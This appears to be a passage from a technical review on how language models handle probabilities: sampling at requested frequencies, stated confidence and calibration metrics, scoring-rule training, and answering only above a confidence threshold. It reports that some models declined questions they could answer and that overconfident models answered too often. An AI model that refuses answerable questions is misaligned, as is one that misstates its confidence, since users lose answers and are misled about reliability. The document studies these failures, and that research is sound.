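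There is good evidence that the later stages of training make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, which for two options is the gap between the requested and observed frequencies. For the open model OLMo-2, it was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The pretraining figure is not quite comparable with the others, because the pretrained model's prompt included three worked examples and the other prompts had none. The researchers therefore blended the weights of the pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 while keeping the prompt fixed. The error rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.46 as the tuned version's share increased. Gu and colleagues likewise found that pretrained models chose among the digits 0 to 9 much more evenly than their tuned versions.

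The scores in UnpredictaBench also suggest that instruction tuning lowers performance, although the paper's text describes a modest improvement. The pretrained Llama-3.2-1B passed 11.3% of the text and code problems, while the tuned version passed 2.8%. For Qwen3.5-2B, the pass rate fell from 16.6% to about 13% after tuning.

Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, since the error was already growing during instruction tuning, and pretrained models handled requests with five unequal options poorly. But the results fit a general tendency towards one best answer.

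The software that samples each token supplies the randomness, so for a direct answer of "1" or "0", a language model only has to give "1" a probability of 49%. Jang and colleagues therefore argue that the fault is in the model's probabilities rather than a lack of randomness. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models lack a working internal sampler, which is broadly true of the network itself, but a direct answer does not require one.

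When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually determines the answer before the final token, so any randomness has to come from the reasoning. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it fell below 0.70 and B otherwise. The model applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but its "random" numbers ran only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of biased coin flips, Llama 3.1 was asked for "1" with probability 0.75. In one reply, it wrote that it had no random number generator and would choose a number from the interval for "1".

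### Ways to get 49%

The simplest remedy is to have the model use code. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, when explicitly asked to use code, wrote a correct program and produced the right frequencies. Gu and colleagues found that each Gemini call ran its program in a fresh environment that apparently started the random number generator from the same seed, so every call returned the same "random" value. Telling the model to set the seed from the clock fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction.

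A user can also put a random number in the prompt and let the model convert it into an answer. Gu and colleagues supplied a new random number between 0 and 1 with each call. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters then chose evenly among ten digits, and those with at least 8 billion could also give answers that followed a bell curve. These models could do the arithmetic and lacked only a random number to start from.

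Models can also build up randomness in their own text. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and calculate the answer from it. For "heads" 40% of the time, a model could add up the numeric codes of the characters, divide by 5, and answer "heads" if the remainder is 0 or 1. Each character is a slightly unpredictable choice, and adding many of them evens out the bias. Suppose the characters are independent and $d_i$ is how far the remainder of character $i$ is from an even spread. If $M$, the number of possible remainders, is prime, the bias of the total is at most

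$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n}2d_i$$

With five remainders and $d_i=0.25$ for every character, the limit falls to about 0.001 after ten characters. This explains why a string can work when a single "random" number fails.

With this method, DeepSeek-R1 matched a 30/70 request about as closely as a real random number generator did. GPT-4o, which had always given the 70% option, improved a lot but still matched the request less closely. The method needs reliable arithmetic, so it often fails in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. It also fails if the model uses only the first character.

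Open-ended requests such as "tell me a joke" come with no list of options to draw from. In verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model gives several answers with a probability for each, and software then draws one. It is unclear how much the probabilities help, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method gave about as much variety as asking for all the answers at once, or less. Variety is also a looser goal than matching a stated frequency. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce more varied answers on demand, but that alone wouldn't make a model give an answer 49% of the time when asked to.

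### Stating a frequency and producing it

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the requested distribution, or to list 20 examples that matched it, the error fell from 0.52 with separate calls to about 0.03. Asking for a list also worked for all five other models. The researchers call this a split between what a model knows and what it does.

Knowing the requested frequencies is fairly easy on these tasks because the prompt contains the percentages. The model can copy them or count out 14 As and 6 Bs. GPT-4o wrote ten lists for each request, and the items were in nearly the same order every time, so it was building a list to fit the percentages rather than making 20 random draws.

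Survey questions are a better test, because the model has to supply the percentages itself. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from US opinion polls. One common method, which has the model play 100 different people and adds up their answers, had an average error of 0.46, partly because each simulated person usually gave the same answer on every call. Asking GPT-4o once for the percentages cut the error to 0.22. The model evidently had some information about how opinion divides that its individual answers didn't reflect.

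Yang and Zhang found the same gap when the model had to work out the frequency itself. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material matches two genes equally well, and earlier fragments matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. The prompt requires final results that mirror the true levels, so the model should assign the fragment to A 40% of the time. All five models worked out the 40%, then almost always answered B. B is arguably the better guess for a single fragment, but a model that handles thousands of such fragments this way will assign almost none to gene A.

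Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, call this failure probabilistic miscalibration. They distinguish it from the more familiar kind of miscalibration, in which a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

Whether a model treats 49% as a quantity depends on the task. It does in comparisons, where it can tell 49% from 50%, and it often does in arithmetic, where it can divide an interval at 0.70 and put a given number on the correct side. But when it chooses an answer directly, its choice mostly reflects which option should be more likely, not how much more likely. People have a similar weakness. Someone answering on the spot has no good way to say "1" with a probability of 49% without a watch with a second hand or some other source of chance, much as a model needs a random number or a string.

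A developer who knows the frequency in advance can therefore leave it out of the prompt, use ordinary software to make the random choice, and give the model only the result. This doesn't work when the model has to infer the frequency during a task, as in the gene problem. The model then has to identify that the task requires a random choice and run the random number generator itself.

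## Confidence figures the model states about itself

So far, the user has supplied the number for the model to follow, but a model can also write its own, such as "80% sure" after an answer. This *stated confidence* is a good test of whether the model treats 80% as a quantity, because the prompt doesn't contain the right figure for the model to copy. If the model does treat it as a quantity, about 80% of the answers it labels 80% should be right, and they should be right more often than the answers it labels 60%.

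### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. *Discrimination* is how well those probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and it depends only on their order. A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between each group's accuracy and its average confidence, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the result $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $n$ answers in all and $n_b$ in group $b$:

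$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b|\qquad\qquad\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i(c_i-z_i)^2$$

Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence figures give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% for five answers, four of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right. Then

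$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac{5}{10}|0.8-0.9|+\tfrac{5}{10}|0.4-0.6|=0.15$$

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{4(0.1)^2+1(0.9)^2+2(0.4)^2+3(0.6)^2}{10}=0.225$$

There are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher figure in 12 pairs, the lower figure in 2, and the same figure in 10. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The table shows what happens if only the figures for the ten answers change.

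| Figures stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 9% and 6% | 0.525 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The model in the last row always states its average accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help anyone decide which answers to check. The model in the third row states higher confidence for answers that are more likely to be right, but its figures are far from its actual accuracy.

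Good ECE and AUROC scores don't show that a model has assessed its own answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that used only each question's difficulty, not the answers, got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

### P(True)

Researchers can also measure confidence without having the model write a figure. In a method called P(True), which Xia and colleagues credit to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probabilities of the possible next tokens:

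$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"})+p(\text{"False"})}$$

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, so a model's habit of writing round numbers can't affect it. But calculating it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

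A related method measures confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that this probability depends heavily on the prompt. In five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average token probability for the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Its AUROC for ranking the answers rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The models' stated confidence fell between the two, with an AUROC of 0.70. Token probabilities are therefore a poor standard for judging stated confidence. Accuracy is a better one, and measured against it, the stated figures had an average ECE of 0.43.

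### A few round numbers near the top

According to Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models mostly stated confidence figures between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of 5. Newer models do the same. In *Beyond 0–100* (2026), Dai and Wang asked six of them questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and requested an answer and a whole-number confidence figure from 0 to 100.

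| Model | Most common figure | Share of answers with that figure | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |

Each model's three most common confidence figures covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Dai and Wang report surprisingly low accuracies for these models on school mathematics (78% for GPT-5.2), so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact gaps.

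Reasoning models also tend to state high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three such models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers.

Models give extreme figures partly because of how they are asked. Jhang had models estimate the probability of everyday statements, which is a different task from judging their own answers. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered the share of figures at the ends of the scale by 7 to 39 percentage points in all 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

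### Changing the scale or the wording

If a model's stated confidence represents a real quantity, the model should be able to express it as 8 out of 10, 80 out of 100 or 0.8. Dai and Wang scored scales by how well the confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty. The maximum score was 1. Moving from 0–100 to 0–10 changed the scores of seven models by at most 0.03. A scale of 0–20 worked best for all seven, but the gain was modest (from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2).

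Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B to state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 and another to use a whole number from 0 to 9, and found neither format clearly better. On mathematics, decimals gave a slightly better AUROC (0.82 against 0.79). On other tasks, decimals again had a slightly better AUROC but a worse ECE (0.33 against 0.26).

The models did worse on unusual scales. Dai and Wang told them that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty. On that scale, a model that is 50% sure should write 80, and one that writes 95 out of habit is reporting only 87.5% confidence. The models kept giving figures near the top of the scale, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21% of Qwen3-30B's figures were clearly outside the permitted range, and 58% of GPT-5.2's figures were multiples of 5, although only 19% of the whole numbers in that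 range are.

Rewording the answer also changes the stated confidence. Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. When a trivia question had several accepted spellings of its answer, the standard one got 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative. A correct answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of these pairs both answers got the same figure, and in 22% the wrong answer got the higher one. These models were small, but the result raises the same problem as Xia and colleagues' simulation, which is that the figure may depend more on the question than on the answer.

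### Training with a squared penalty

In the earlier guessing example, a model that earned one point per correct guess did best by always giving the likelier answer. A squared penalty encourages different behaviour. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $c$. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the penalty is smallest when $c=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. ECE isn't one, because a model can also bring ECE to zero by always stating its average accuracy.

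Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, applied the Brier score to the tokens in which a model writes its confidence. After the model answers, the training software reads the probability $q_i$ of each figure $i$ from 0 to 100 and computes

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(z-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.98 when the model puts all the probability on 99 and 0.0025 when it puts it all on 5. Averaged over right and wrong outcomes, each figure's penalty again grows with its squared distance from the true chance of being right. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all the probability on the figure nearest that chance, such as 67 for a chance of two in three. The software uses only whether each answer was right, so nobody has to know the correct confidence in advance.

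Li and colleagues trained three models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. The training used percentages, but it also improved the ranking of answers when the models had to give their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", so they had evidently learned more than which digits to write.

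Reinforcement learning can use the same penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed the reward

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

A model that states its true chance $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains why the penalty needs an upper limit. Suppose the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then receive $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive 0.

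Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used an equivalent reward to cut a model's ECE on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.230, so the trained model's figures must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

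Wang and colleagues got weaker results when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward:

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks | Brier, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Calibration reward | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then calibration reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

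On the other tasks, the model trained only with the reward had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 it would have received by always stating its average accuracy, 44%, as its confidence. Its stated confidence also varied too little with difficulty, much as responses varied too little with formality settings. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

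Wang and colleagues blame the narrow range of confidence figures the model states before training. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the figures the model tries, and it adjusts each in proportion to the probability that the model writes it. A model that writes "30%" once in a thousand answers can hardly learn when 30% would be right. They also report that AUROC did not rise during training, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in their test results.

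*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer case of training that got stuck. In the longest of several runs with a similar reward, Qwen3-14B's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Fine-tuning the same starting model on example figures lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.031. The researchers had tuned the reinforcement learning only lightly, so a better set-up might have worked.

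Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning in the last row of the table widens the range of confidence figures the model gives. Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then used equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model was also trained to write low figures.

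### From numbers to words and back

Perhaps models overuse 95% because they don't understand what lower percentages mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* without asking models to rate their own answers. They asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions of probability stood for, and compared the replies with averages from 20 studies of people.

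On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave nearly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher values than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, though people's answers for it vary widely. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader has in mind, the reader will underestimate the risk even when the model's estimate is correct.

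In a round-trip test, Petridis and colleagues also gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word or phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate call what number that phrase meant. The error is the distance between the two numbers. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. A model that uses only $k$ evenly spaced values would have an average error of at least $25/k$.

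| Model | Different numbers returned | Unavoidable error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50. Mistral-7B was the only one whose results were indistinguishable from chance under every statistical correction tried.

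The larger models therefore use the whole scale fairly consistently when translating between numbers and words. GPT-5.2 can turn a number into words and recover it to within about 7 points, so a poor grasp of percentages can't explain why it stated 95% confidence for 42% of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests.

### Human phrasing or an internal estimate

One explanation is that the model learned the figure as a phrase from people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people state probabilities. People often round to multiples of 5, saying 50 instead of 47, and they also use round numbers when they don't know the exact value. A model trained on their writing could learn "95%" as a way of sounding sure. This fits the round figures on the scale from 3 to 38, which a careful conversion would rarely produce. It could also explain some of the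 discrimination. If people hedge more on difficult subjects, a model that copies them will state lower figures where it is more often wrong.

Alternatively, the model may form its own estimate, which the stated figure roughly reflects. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence for this, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The network's state just after the answer already contains information about confidence, before the prompt mentions confidence, and steering that state changes the figure the model writes. The state explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude from their model's internal states that training sharpened an existing signal.

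Both explanations are probably partly right. The internal estimate would explain how the figures rank, and human habits would explain which digits the model uses. Kim and Kang found only a small gap between right and plausible wrong answers, which suggests that the estimate itself can be crude, at least in small models.

A user can correct the figures by testing the model on questions with known answers. If the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 85% of the time, the user can read 95% as 85%. This improves calibration, but it doesn't show which answers with the same figure are more likely to be right. In Dai and Wang's tests, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in about two thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those were wrong.

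## Thresholds: answer only if you are 75% sure

People often want a confidence figure to decide whether to trust an answer or look it up. A user can leave part of that decision to the model by telling it to answer only if it is at least 75% sure, and otherwise to abstain. This number is a threshold, written $t$. To follow the instruction, the model has to compare $t$ with its own chance of being right, which the prompt doesn't contain.

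### The scoring rule

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proposed a scoring rule that gives the threshold an exact meaning. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores $t$, and a wrong answer scores 0. The prompt states these scores before the model answers. Most popular benchmarks give abstaining the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. Developers who choose between models by these benchmark scores therefore tend to favour models that guess.

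If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$ on average, while abstaining always scores $t$. Answering therefore has the higher expected score only when $p>t$.

The same rule can take the form of a penalty for errors. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ doesn't change which choice is better, and it gives

$$\text{right}=1\qquad\qquad\text{abstain}=0\qquad\qquad\text{wrong}=-\frac{t}{1-t}$$

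The penalty for an error is 1 at $t=0.5$, 3 at $t=0.75$ and 9 at $t=0.9$. The best decisions are therefore the same whether abstaining earns 75% of a point or an error loses 3 points.

The table gives expected total scores on ten questions that a model has a 98%, 95%, 92%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 40% and 20% chance of answering correctly. The scores use the original rule, where abstaining earns $t$.

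| $t$ | Questions answered | Accuracy of those answers | Score for following the rule | Score for always abstaining | Score for always answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70% | 6.95 | 0 | 6.95 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 79% | 7.35 | 5.00 | 6.95 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 90% | 8.25 | 7.50 | 6.95 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 95% | 9.15 | 9.00 | 6.95 |

Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, falls from 100% to 30%. The benefit of choosing well which questions to answer also shrinks. At $t=0.9$, a model that follows the rule perfectly scores only 0.15 points more than one that never answers.

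As the threshold $t$ rises, the model should keep answering a given question until $t$ reaches $p$, its probability of being correct, and then abstain. This abrupt switch was a failure for requested frequencies, but here it is what the user asked for. The switch happens at different values of $t$ for different questions, so coverage, the share of questions answered, usually declines gradually. How fast it should decline depends on the probabilities. If a model had a 95% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, its coverage should be 50% at both $t=0.5$ and $t=0.9$.

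We therefore can't say what a model's coverage should be without knowing its probabilities. But if those probabilities don't depend on $t$, coverage should never rise as $t$ rises, and the model should never decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three things a model needs to follow a threshold and benefit from it. The model must be able to abstain, apply the threshold to a probability of being right, and have and use a reasonable estimate of that probability. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model can abstain.

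### Four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. After each question, the prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below $t$, and gave the score for abstaining. At $t=0$ it told the model never to abstain. All four models abstained on more questions as $t$ rose, as they should have.

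The table gives their average scores on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0. The figures for 0.75 and 0.9 are as Moon quotes them.

| Model | $t=0$ | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At the two higher thresholds, every model would have scored better by never answering. The scores also put a limit on how accurate the answers were. If a model answers a share $v$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of those right, its average score is

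$$v\,\frac{a-t}{1-t}$$

Since $v$ can't exceed 1, Gemini's score of −1.50 at $t=0.9$ means at most 75% of its answers were right. The limits for the other three are between 77% and 80%. If the models had followed the rule with accurate estimates, more than 90% of their answers would have been right.

The negative scores don't show which requirement the models failed to meet. A model might apply the threshold correctly to a poor estimate, answering whenever it is "95% sure" although such answers are right only 75% of the time. Kalai and colleagues interpret the scores as this kind of overconfidence. Another model might have good estimates but give the threshold too little weight. Both would answer too often and get the same score.

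The models did respond to the instruction never to abstain. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of the questions right with no scoring rule in the prompt and 46% with the instruction, so it had been declining questions that it could sometimes answer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy because it answered nearly every question, though over three quarters of its answers were wrong. Once the prompts stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was the more accurate of the two.

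### A line that matters more than the number

Moon used the same rule on small open models and varied the threshold and the wording separately. The main set was 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The comparison used 500 short factual questions. In half the conditions, Moon added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

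At $t=0.75$, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, which is the wrong direction. Moon also tested eight other models, three of which are in the last rows of this table of abstention rates:

| Model | Rule only: $t=0.5$ | 0.75 | 0.9 | With the added line: $t=0.5$ | 0.75 | 0.9 |
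|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can hardly abstain more, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rates still rose by only about 3 points.

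A flat rate might also be correct, as in the example where half the probabilities were 95% and half were 30%. For the 12 checkpoints, this would require nearly every question to have a less than 50% chance of being answered correctly. With the added line, the released OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions at $t=0.5$, and it got 32% of those right when forced to answer. Declining them all is reasonable if the model can't tell which ones it would get right. But a different method, described below, picked out 46% of the questions on average over the checkpoints, and the models got 71% of those right. The models' own probabilities therefore contained enough information to answer many more questions at $t=0.5$.

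Without the added line, the models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one. No fixed probability of being right makes both decisions consistent with the rule. Over five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal. For the released OLMo 3 7B, the figure was 40%. Random sampling can't explain the reversals, because Moon always took the most probable token. But a new number in the prompt might tip close decisions, or change how likely the model is to be right.

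Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. All of these were tested on the same checkpoints, and the first three state a threshold of 75%:

| Wording | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Points for right answers and penalties for wrong ones | 24% |
| Say "I don't know" if below 75%, with a score for each outcome | 35% |
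| Say "I don't know" if you do not know, with no threshold | 55% |

The everyday request in the first row had the least effect, and the one with no number had the most. The added "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and forbids any longer reply. Asking for a short reply didn't raise abstention by itself (the rate was 9%), so the effect probably comes from naming the reply.

With the added line, the models answered few questions, but they got 81% to 84% of those right, depending on the threshold. They would have got only 47% right if they had answered every question. The models could evidently distinguish easier questions from harder ones, but they didn't answer more questions when the threshold was lower.

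### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow a threshold only because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon put the probability in the prompt. The model saw a question, its own earlier answer, a statement that the answer had a $c$% probability of being correct, and the rule with its threshold. It then had to either give that answer or abstain, which only required comparing the two numbers.

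Moon scored the result by comparing the probability of giving the answer, $P(c,t)$, at $t=0.5$ and $t=0.9$. For $c$ of 60, 70, 80 and 85, the model should answer at the lower threshold and abstain at the higher one. For 20, 40 and 95, its choice should be the same at both. The score is the difference between the two averages:

$$E=\operatorname*{mean}_{c\in\{60,70,80,85\}}\big[P(c,0.5)-P(c,0.9)\big]\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{c\in\{20,40,95\}}\big[P(c,0.5)-P(c,0.9)\big]$$

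A model that follows the rule scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

Even a model whose choices change gradually around the right threshold would get a low score, so Moon also estimated the value of $c$ at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. For the released OLMo 3 7B, this value was 55% when the prompt set the threshold at 50%, 64% at 75%, and 68% at 90%. It rose 13 points while the threshold in the prompt rose 40. For the released Tulu 3 8B, the value fell from 11% to 5% as the threshold rose, so the model became slightly more willing to answer.

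Tulu 3 also weighted its own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt. This may be sensible if the model has reason to doubt the figure, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and Tulu 3's checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. So some of the models can compare two percentages to some degree, but they mostly stop when the prompt includes a real answer.

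Two of the larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. Yet their abstention rose by only about 3 points when they had to judge their own answers. They could apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt, but this ability hardly affected their decisions when they had to supply the probability themselves.

### Larger models and multiple-choice questions

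Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options. They first measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities and adjusted these figures to match its accuracy. They then added a fifth option for abstaining.

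Even with no threshold in the prompt, low confidence predicted abstention in all four models. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted its choices far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

The researchers then tried to change Gemma's confidence directly. They took its average internal state on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted its average state on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted this difference while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of these questions at the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

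This is good evidence that something in the network's state controls abstention, but it may not be confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option. A direction built from that contrast could represent a preference for abstaining, and adding it would then change the abstention rate whether or not the model was more confident. The abstentions also seem poorly targeted. When Gemma answered only a third of the questions, 59% of its answers were right, compared with 54% when it answered 93% of them.

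In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues put a threshold $T$ in the prompt and varied it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They told the model to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, then give its answer if the estimate was above $T$, or choose "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. To describe the pattern, they fitted a curve of the form

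$$P(\text{abstain})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-T_{50})/\tau}}$$

$T_{50}$ is the threshold at which the model abstains half the time, and it depends on the model's confidence $C$. The parameter $\tau$ sets how gradually the model moves from answering to abstaining as the threshold $T$ rises. A model that follows the rule has $T_{50}=C$ and $\tau$ close to 0. For GPT-4o, leaving out a small effect of question difficulty, $T_{50}=1.80\,C-97.6$ and $\tau=31$, with $T$ and $C$ in percent.

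When GPT-4o was 80% confident, $T_{50}$ was therefore about 46%. By this curve, it would abstain 24% of the time at a threshold of 10%, 53% at 50%, and 80% at 90%. The correct rates are 0%, 0% and 100%. This response is also compressed, and the model is too cautious at low thresholds.

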